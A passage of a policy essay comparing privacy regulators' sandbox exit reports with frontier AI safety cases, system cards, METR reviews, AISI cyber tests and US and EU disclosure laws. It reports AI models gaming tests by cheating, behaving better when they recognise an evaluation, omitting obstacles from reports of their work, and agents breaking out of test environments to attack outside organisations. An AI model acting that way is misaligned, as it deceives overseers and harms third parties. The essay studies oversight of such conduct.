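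This is a fairly persuasive defence of the regulators. A company planning research like Onfido's needs to know that labelling people by country may create sensitive data, but not that the gap between Africa and Europe fell from 63 times to 2.5. Preparing evidence for outsiders also takes time that a small authority could spend on inspections. And some frankness may depend on privacy. Paul and Åm accept that informal conversations can be a useful way to tell a participant where the limits are.

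But the Norwegian evaluators wanted more evidence and depth even for teaching. They recommended stricter requirements for the reports so that AI developers could apply the findings in their own work. They also suggested publishing separate versions for readers with different levels of expertise. A developer who wants to reduce bias in face recognition will learn much more from Onfido's paper than from the ICO's statement that the results appear successful.

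The ICO is judging as well as teaching when it writes that a company has probably complied with the law and has reportedly reduced bias "significantly". Onfido may not advertise itself as ICO-approved, but a bank choosing an identity checking service could still find those words reassuring. A regulator that publishes a favourable judgment others may rely on should also publish enough evidence for them to check it.

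## What frontier developers and their outside reviewers publish

The ICO said that Onfido had significantly reduced bias but gave no error rates. Frontier developers, by contrast, publish plenty of results, but readers often have to guess how those results led to the decision to release a model. The assessment of biological capabilities alone takes up pages 7 to 22 of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

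### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has four parts. The *claim* is what the developer wants people to accept, such as that a model is safe to use as a coding agent inside the company for the next six months. The *argument* is the reasoning behind the claim, such as that the model has shown no tendency to sabotage code and that staff would notice if it tried. The *evidence* is the test results and other records that support the argument. The *assumptions* are the conditions that must hold for the argument to work, such as that the company will give the model no more access than it had during the tests. If an engineer later lets the model deploy its own code, the claim may no longer hold, even though every test result was correct.

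The simplest argument is that the model cannot do the harm. This argument needs only capability evaluations, but a low score is weak evidence unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. The argument also stops holding as models improve. OpenAI can no longer use it for cyberattacks, because GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical", a level in the company's safety framework for very dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them.

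A developer in that position can argue that safeguards prevent the harm, such as filtering requests, restricting who can use the model, or monitoring what the model does. The evidence comes mainly from testers who try to get past these safeguards, so the developer has to show that the testers were as skilled and persistent as real attackers. The argument applies only to versions of the model that have the safeguards.

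The third option is to argue that the model would not do the harm even if it had the chance. This argument concerns the model's own conduct, not misuse by people. Developers test this claim by giving the model opportunities to misbehave, but a model that recognises a test may behave better. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

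A model can also pass every test and still misbehave in use. If its true rate of misbehaviour were 0.3 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.997^1000) of getting through 1,000 independent tests without a failure, so a clean result doesn't quite rule out that rate. Over a million real tasks, it would produce about 3,000 incidents. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

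### System cards

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. Most of the seven safety points that open the card describe improvements on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI also reports that the new model is harder to monitor. The November card for GPT-6.2 includes similar admissions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and the card includes a section on misaligned behaviour found by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Participants in privacy sandboxes have rarely published this much evidence against their own products.

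Many of the results compare a new model with an older one. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The card's overview doesn't give the number of flags, so "half" could mean 5 instead of 10 or 500 instead of 1,000. This kind of result supports the claim that the new model is safer than the old one, but to justify a release, the company needs to show that the new model is safe enough. That would follow only if the old model was safe enough.

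OpenAI published its definition of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity before the release. A model reaches the threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Terms like "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgment, but an outsider can compare the definition with test results.

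OpenAI also said at that stage that it could not rule out the Critical level. This is a cautious approach, because the company has to act unless it can show that the model falls below the threshold. Readers have less reason to be suspicious when a company concludes that its own model is dangerous, since that conclusion commits it to costly safeguards, so they need the most detail when a company concludes that a model is below a threshold.

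OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates, in its contents list, the evaluations used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". Readers can see from this which results counted towards the rating, but not what score would have changed it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating for biology but was "not so confident that they don't". Even a close reader can do little more than express unease without knowing the required scores.

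Anthropic's cards raise a different problem because each covers one model in two forms. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the form for general use, with extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has a different level of safeguards. A safety case covers a stated use in a stated setting, so the two forms need separate cases. The case for Fable can rest largely on its safeguards, whereas the case for Mythos has to rely more on who gets access. Anthropic initially offered the previous version, Mythos 5, only to selected partners, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai.

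A reader therefore has to know which form produced each result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, published in June, had the wrong name on several charts. Anthropic corrected the charts two days later and recorded the change in a public log, along with other small errors.

OpenAI keeps a log too. It records that the company corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the test wrongly, and that it removed a chart comparing models "to reduce confusion". Regulators rarely revisit their exit reports in this way. But a log written by the company only partly replaces the earlier text, because readers need a copy of the removed chart to judge whether it was confusing.

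For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google DeepMind published a short model card and a separate report on the dangerous capabilities that its safety framework covers.

### How well developers report their tests

A test result can depend heavily on how testers score it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. eWEEK (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes completed tasks by what METR classified as cheating. The time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, though METR considers its test unreliable at that length. A company that published either figure alone, without the scoring rule, would mislead its readers.

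Some secrecy makes a test better. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict the outcomes of biology experiments. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have learned the answers from published papers. But outsiders can't repeat the test, at least until the academics publish. With only 21 experiments, the score would also be fairly uncertain. OpenAI appropriately calls the test exploratory.

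STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, covers evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it report what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. The effect on decisions is the hardest of these to find in system cards, and a developer can report the other two without explaining why it released the model.

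The best-known scored comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities. In its December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, since the researchers added new questions and assessed several companies for the first time. The index also covers topics such as training data and computing power, so a company could score well and still publish a weak argument that its model is safe.

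### A government test of two OpenAI models

AISI, a government research organisation, publishes its own test results. Its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team wrote *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026. The team tested whether the models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had been through a security review. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Unlike the public, the testers could run the models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

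AISI's blog post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs. If its true success rate were 78 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so even this few runs are good evidence that the model usually succeeds under these conditions. Readers can calculate this only because the number of runs is public.

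AISI also reports the test's limits. The network had no active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than intended. A tester that wanted a dramatic headline might have left out the mistake, since it makes the result somewhat less impressive.

The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating. In a safety case, this would rule out the argument that the models cannot do the harm. The test did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, because the testers had turned them off. The release decision depends on those safeguards. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months when the report came out. AISI expects to test other companies' models.

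Private testers publish results as well. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company reports how often two OpenAI models succeeded on its FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model is clearly better than the older one, but the difficulty labels are puzzling. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and the newer one did better on hard than on medium. The labels may reflect what is difficult for people, or there may be too few challenges for the differences to mean much. Either way, readers can see from Irregular's breakdown that a system card saying only that a model had failed most "hard" challenges would give a poor idea of what it could do.

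### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are closer to safety cases than system cards are. Its pilot report, released in October 2025, covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, and it extended this claim to future models within a specified scope. It published one review by an internal team and one by METR alongside the report.

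METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. It explains that the reviewers saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, as well as other material. They could therefore judge whether the deletions hid anything that would change a reader's mind, which the public can't do. No third party checks the omissions in a British exit report.

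The next review shows how an argument can change under criticism. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was dated 11 February 2026, and Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both versions and published both reviews, with an appendix on how the two differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the March version and promised a new review if any further changes affected its opinions. The public never sees earlier drafts of the ICO's exit reports.

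METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the March version and has a section on the redactions Anthropic planned for the public release. METR thought Anthropic's report mostly presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved it in places.

METR was more critical of the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR had seen non-public material, including some from an earlier review, so redactions alone do not explain its objection.

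METR criticized Anthropic's argument. It could believe that the risk was low and still think that Anthropic had failed to show it. This distinction helps readers, who might otherwise take a correct conclusion as a sign of good reasoning. The closest equivalent among the exit reports is Datatilsynet's rejection of NTNU's impact assessment, where readers could also see both documents.

METR reached this verdict in an updated review that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published the update in May with the original review, again with an account of the differences. Opus 4.6 had come out in February, so the criticism could affect only later decisions. Anthropic doesn't need METR's approval to release a model.

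The reviews have since become regular. METR published one on the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and one on the automated research section on 5 November. By then, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A review that takes two or three months is too slow to keep pace with the development of these models, though it may be faster than an exit report.

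### From test result to release: the gpt-oss models

OpenAI's decision to release its gpt-oss models in August 2025 is one of the easiest release decisions to follow because both the company and an outside reviewer wrote about it. The models have open weights, meaning anyone can download and modify them, including by removing their safeguards. OpenAI can't recall a model if it turns out to be dangerous. It therefore needed to show that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could not give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks even if someone retrained it for that purpose.

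*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers did this retraining themselves. They tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release. It saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and test transcripts. The draft results and the transcripts came from a different model, o4-mini, which OpenAI had retrained in the same way. METR and other reviewers could then ask OpenAI's researchers questions. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned testing, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not evaluate whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

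METR made 17 recommendations and later counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Subject | Recommended | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to show its full ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI's own count was nine. The difference may come from a recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. Readers can look into this in an appendix to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, which lists the recommendations OpenAI adopted and the ones it did not. None of the ICO exit reports discussed so far has such a list, though it would be easy to add and would show at a glance which advice a participant had rejected.

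Some of the changes were substantial. METR had asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. An earlier version had overstated how well models performed, so OpenAI fixed the test and ran it again on all the models. OpenAI also made the retraining more like the test by adding deliberately flawed biology protocols to the data.

The argument for release then went roughly as follows:

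1. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible and tested it.
2. The retrained model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model with closed weights.
3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity.
4. The retrained gpt-oss model was therefore below "High" too.
5. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

An outsider can examine the first two steps in the paper but can't see the reasoning behind the third. The fourth follows if the second and third are right. In biology, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four tests METR discusses, all except ProtocolQA. On a newer test, TroubleshootingBench, o3 also fell short of the experts. If a model has to beat the experts on all four tests to count as "High", o3 was below the threshold. If three are enough, o3 was above it, and showing that gpt-oss did worse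 than o3 would not have shown that gpt-oss was below "High".

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria and a justification for them. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds or explain how it had chosen them.

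The two answers are compatible, since a company can fix its thresholds in advance and still consider other evidence. But pre-registration is meant to stop people from moving the threshold after seeing the score, and outsiders can check this only if they, or someone they trust, saw the threshold beforehand. METR suggested that companies share concrete thresholds with the public or with reviewers before running the tests. Knowing whether the pass mark was three tests or four seems unlikely to help an attacker.

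OpenAI's researchers also explain the last step only in part. They write that the results "contributed to" the decision, which implies there were other reasons. One may have been the comparison with other open models. The researchers found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from such models but did not substantially advance them. This is a different kind of argument, because it depends on what competitors have already released. If every company relies on it in turn, each release can add little risk while the total grows considerably.

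OpenAI stated an important assumption, that the attacker had limited resources. METR points out that this excluded, for example, a biology start-up that did major retraining and then released the improved weights. A reader who thinks this scenario likely can reject the conclusion without disputing any test results, which is what a stated assumption in a safety case should allow.

### Who approves the review

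METR wrote its gpt-oss review under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish it. At OpenAI's request, METR made one material edit, removing a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft because drafts were confidential. The comparison was part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. METR says its conclusions did not change, but the deletion concerns the point on which it was most critical, and readers can't judge how much the comparison would have added.

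They know about the deletion only because METR disclosed it in a footnote. METR has been similarly open about other reviews. For GPT-5, METR's Sato wrote in an online comment that the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of them affected the conclusions or tone, and considered this kind of company review reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

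The ICO has the final say over its exit reports, but METR depends on companies for access and, in these cases, for permission to publish. A company could probably prevail in a disagreement by refusing either one. METR's published criticisms suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have tolerated a fair amount of disagreement, but outsiders could not easily learn of a review that a company had blocked.

In a more recent project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication. METR calls this "a meaningful improvement" on the earlier arrangements but also warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

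## What the law makes developers publish and lets them withhold

METR sees only what a company agrees to show it, but a legislature can order disclosure. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose something about their models' risks. Anyone who wants to check a release decision needs to know whether, under each law, the developer must publish its reasoning or only its results, whether a regulator comments in public, whether the developer must explain its redactions, and whether outsiders can obtain anything more.

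| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Reasoning or results? | General rules and summaries of results | General rules "in detail" and summaries of results | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | At most a summary |
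| Does a regulator comment? | Yearly report to lawmakers on anonymised incidents | The same, plus anything else relevant to safety | As in New York | Speeches and press statements so far |
| Are redactions explained? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | A summary doesn't show what is missing |
| Can outsiders get more? | Not incident reports or internal risk summaries | Not incident reports or internal risk summaries | Not these, nor the auditor's papers | Possibly, by requesting documents |

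### Which models and risks the American laws cover

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) came first, and New York and Illinois follow most of its wording. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The definition depends on the computing power used to train a model, not its ability. If a company finds a way to train an equally capable model with less computing power, it may not have to publish anything about that model. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes.

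The laws are about *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
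- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition's wording on cyberattacks is narrow. It seems to exclude an attack in which a hacker directs the model closely at every step, however much damage it does, because the hacker is providing human oversight.

### What developers must publish

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its capability thresholds, how it reviews test results and safeguards when deciding on a release, and how it uses outside reviewers. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

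The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report summarizes the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developer took under the framework. The developer can include this information in a system card.

In the earlier invented example, a company's model completed three of ten hacking tasks. California would require the company to describe how it approaches setting thresholds and to summarise the test result. The company would also have to justify a change to its rules, but it would not have to explain why a model with that score was safe to release, or justify any other decision it made under those rules.

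The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding than California's law. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while in California it must describe how it "approaches" each one. A strict regulator could argue that a detailed account of thresholds includes the pass marks, like those OpenAI declined to share with METR in the gpt-oss review. The developer could reply that it had described its method in detail and that the law doesn't mention scores. Nobody will know which reading prevails until the state or a court applies the law.

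All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives readers some reason to believe the published results, but the penalties are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

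### Redactions and summaries

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must then describe the character and justification of each redaction, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the unredacted information for five years. The American laws are stricter about redaction than the ICO's sandbox terms.

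But developers have to explain only what they redact, and the transparency report needs to contain only summaries. Suppose a developer runs twelve biology tests and writes that "results were mixed but below our threshold". It has left out twelve scores without redacting anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission. A summary that mentioned only the reassuring tests could break the ban on misleading statements, but a summary can be honest and still give too little detail for anyone to check it.

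The five-year rule mainly helps investigators, because the company should still have the text it removed if a model later causes serious harm. SB 53 doesn't expressly give the public, or even the state agency that receives developers' reports, a right to see that text.

### What only the government sees

Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. These summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York.

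Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

All three states exempt the developers' incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests. California's legislature justified this by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason for secrecy while a weakness can still be exploited, but a weaker one after the company has fixed it, and the exemption has no end date. By contrast, the ICO has to weigh each request for sandbox documents.

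California and Illinois protect safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. These protections do not cover telling a journalist.

The public may learn something from the yearly reports that state agencies must send to lawmakers. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. They will contain anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, so readers probably won't be able to connect an incident to a particular model or safety argument. In New York and Illinois, the agency must also include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. New York's law also lets its office consider new publication requirements for developers.

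The reports may also miss incidents that many people would expect them to include. During tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations. A break-in counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that escaped through a badly configured network without deceiving anyone might never appear in a state's figures.

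### The audit in Illinois

California's final version of SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside auditors. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version that would have required annual audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

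The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then writes a report that covers:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency;
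- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- the developer's internal controls;
- the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed;
- conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit.

An Illinois auditor could settle some questions that outsiders cannot. For example, the auditor could ask for the dated document showing whether OpenAI set its gpt-oss thresholds before running the tests.

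However, the auditor only has to check compliance, not judge whether the developer's argument is sound. If a framework sets the threshold at five hacking tasks out of ten, the auditor can confirm that the company used that threshold and that the model completed three, but doesn't have to ask whether five is too high. METR's objection to the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report would fall outside what the Illinois audit must cover. An auditor could volunteer such an objection, but a company that dislikes it can hire another auditor the following year.

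Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. The developer makes the redactions itself, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the published copy must describe and justify them. The state also receives the redacted copy. If officials obtain the full version or the auditor's working papers, those documents are exempt from freedom of information requests.

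This is still more than the public gets from any other provision of the four laws. Readers will see an outsider's account of how a developer runs its safety process, along with any recommendations the developer does not redact. They can then check the next year's audit to see whether anything changed.

Illinois also requires developers to make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then compare companies' results automatically, but they could not verify a claim if the summary left out the data behind it.

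### The EU: a full report for the regulator

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. *Systemic risk* is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of these models.

A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is optional, and a company can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET says signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty.

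Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a model report before putting a model on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, the report details how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls these reports "basically system cards" for the AI Office. The speaker lists four risks that every signatory must manage: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Including manipulation makes the code broader than the American laws.

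The AI Office can therefore read a developer's risk analysis before release, which no American state agency is entitled to do under these laws. The public gets at most a summary, which doesn't show where the developer has made cuts, so readers can't judge whether they were justified. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) refers in its statement of principles to "proportionate protection of sensitive information". That protection need not cover the developer's reasons for considering a risk acceptable.

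Outsiders can ask the Commission for more under the EU's general rules on access to documents, which cover documents that companies have sent to the EU institutions. The rules make exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, but a requester can argue that an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A requester seems unlikely to get a complete model report, but the Commission would have to weigh the request, unlike an American state that can rely on a blanket exemption.

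Developers also report serious incidents to the AI Office first. According to BCLP, they have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A European who wants to read about a model's risks may learn more from the documents that California requires, because developers publish them on their own websites.

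### How the rules are working so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and reports from two developers gave it a reason to use it. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said publicly in October that the Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies. Outsiders therefore know roughly what the Office asked, but not which documents it found inadequate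 or why.

The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December 2026 or wait until January. As of 6 December, its spokesperson had confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, a much more serious threat than the American penalties.

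The companies may have a strong defence. The AI Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The American laws, by contrast, expressly require developers to assess the risks of using their models internally.

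In the United States, California's first yearly report is not yet due, so there are no official incident figures by which to judge its law. New York weakened its law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations without enough detail. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that both laws could be "prime targets" for a federal challenge. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

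### Whether regulators publish their own reasoning

None of the three American laws requires a state agency to say whether it finds a developer's safety argument convincing. The Commission hasn't published its view of the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Privacy regulators have sometimes published their reasons for acting against a frontier developer. In 2023, Italy's regulator temporarily stopped OpenAI from using the data of ChatGPT users in Italy. Its published reasons concerned privacy law and the lack of age checks, not dangerous capabilities. Britain's AISI publishes findings on dangerous capabilities but has no power to block a release.

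An EU investigation could produce the first detailed public reasoning from a regulator with authority over frontier AI safety. The EU treaties require the Commission to give reasons for its formal decisions, though it could remove confidential material before publishing those decisions. The reasons would probably concern how OpenAI and Anthropic contained their models during testing, not why either company judged a model safe enough to release.

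## Does the case for copying exit reports hold?

The case for publishing exit reports on frontier AI models is an argument by analogy. Privacy regulators work through a risky product with its developer and publish the reasoning, so a public body could do the same with the companies that build the most capable models. The argument needs at least seven premises:

1. Exit reports show real reasoning, including conclusions the participant did not want.
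2. Publishing the reasoning lets outsiders find errors.
3. Developers will take part even though the report will be public.
4. The public body that writes the report is competent and independent.
5. Questions about privacy and questions about frontier safety are alike.
6. Authors can separate dangerous or secret details from the reasoning.
7. Reports can keep pace with the products.

If exit reports contained no real reasoning, they would not be worth copying. That would be a more serious problem than developers refusing to volunteer, since a legislature can compel them.

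### Premise 1: the reasoning is real

Datatilsynet published its doubts about NAV's sick leave model, the police's PrevBOT, and a plan by a consortium of universities and municipalities to train a model on data about how pupils use learning apps. As Paul and Åm recount, Datatilsynet and the consortium debated whether the schools' legal obligations covered this use of the data. Datatilsynet accepted that schools must provide a good education and help each pupil progress, but it was not convinced that they strictly needed a data-heavy AI system to do so. After two workshops, it concluded that the existing legal basis was insufficient. Readers can see which step in the consortium's argument failed.

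A sceptic could reply that Datatilsynet avoided giving a plain answer. It did not tell NAV or the schools project "you cannot do this". At the launch of the PrevBOT report, officials said that 10 to 12 of its pages dealt with whether the police could train the model on real court cases, and that the answer wasn't necessarily a clear yes or no. Paul and Åm warn that such advice can "mask conflict avoidance decisions as non-decisions". Hiding a decision this way would be a bigger problem for a frontier model, because somebody has to decide whether to release it.

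The premise is also weaker where participants write the reports. The banking group Eika and the consultancy KPMG wrote a report on sharing data to stop payment fraud. According to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, the companies also made the legal assessments, with guidance from the privacy and financial regulators.

The premise therefore holds for reports written by regulators, mainly on legal questions. Their reasoning about how well a model works is much thinner.

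### Premise 2: outsiders find errors

Good evidence shows that regulators reuse what they learn in a sandbox. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* (2024) describes how a project with Yoti, an age-estimation company, led the ICO to change its definition of when biometric data needs special protection. Two other projects informed its draft guidance on anonymisation. In Norway, Datatilsynet drew on three projects for a guide to telling people about the use of AI.

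Participants have reused earlier work as well. The Gambling Commission used the British sandbox to explore how gambling companies could combine their data to identify customers at risk of harm. An industry body, the Betting and Gaming Council, then entered the sandbox with several companies to develop and test a system.

These examples show that the people involved in a sandbox learn from it, but the examples are weak evidence that publishing exit reports is useful. The ICO learned from Yoti by working with it, and could have changed its guidance without publishing a report.

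Outsiders have criticised exit reports, though the most detailed criticism came from experts whom Agenda Kaupang brought in for an evaluation that Datatilsynet commissioned. Neither the ICO's reviews of its sandbox nor the two outside studies of the Norwegian one describe a regulator correcting a mistake that an outsider found in a published report. The reports may contain few mistakes, but it is also likely that few readers had enough evidence to find any. Datatilsynet did little to analyse who was using its material. One outside expert, who worked on relevant subjects and followed the regulator, said in the evaluation that they had not seen enough of the results.

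Finance has a similar gap in evidence after ten years of sandboxes. Allen (2025) found in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that the limited research measures whether participating firms raise money and obtain patents. It does not show whether sandboxes have improved regulation or benefited anyone else.

The evidence that outside criticism works is better in frontier AI, where Anthropic revised its sabotage argument during METR's review. But METR had access to unpublished material, so this supports expert review more than publication. Reports on frontier models would probably attract more capable readers than Datatilsynet's newsletter did, since researchers and rival companies already study system cards closely. The premise is plausible but not yet proven, and it depends on giving those readers enough evidence to check.

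### Premise 3: developers will take part

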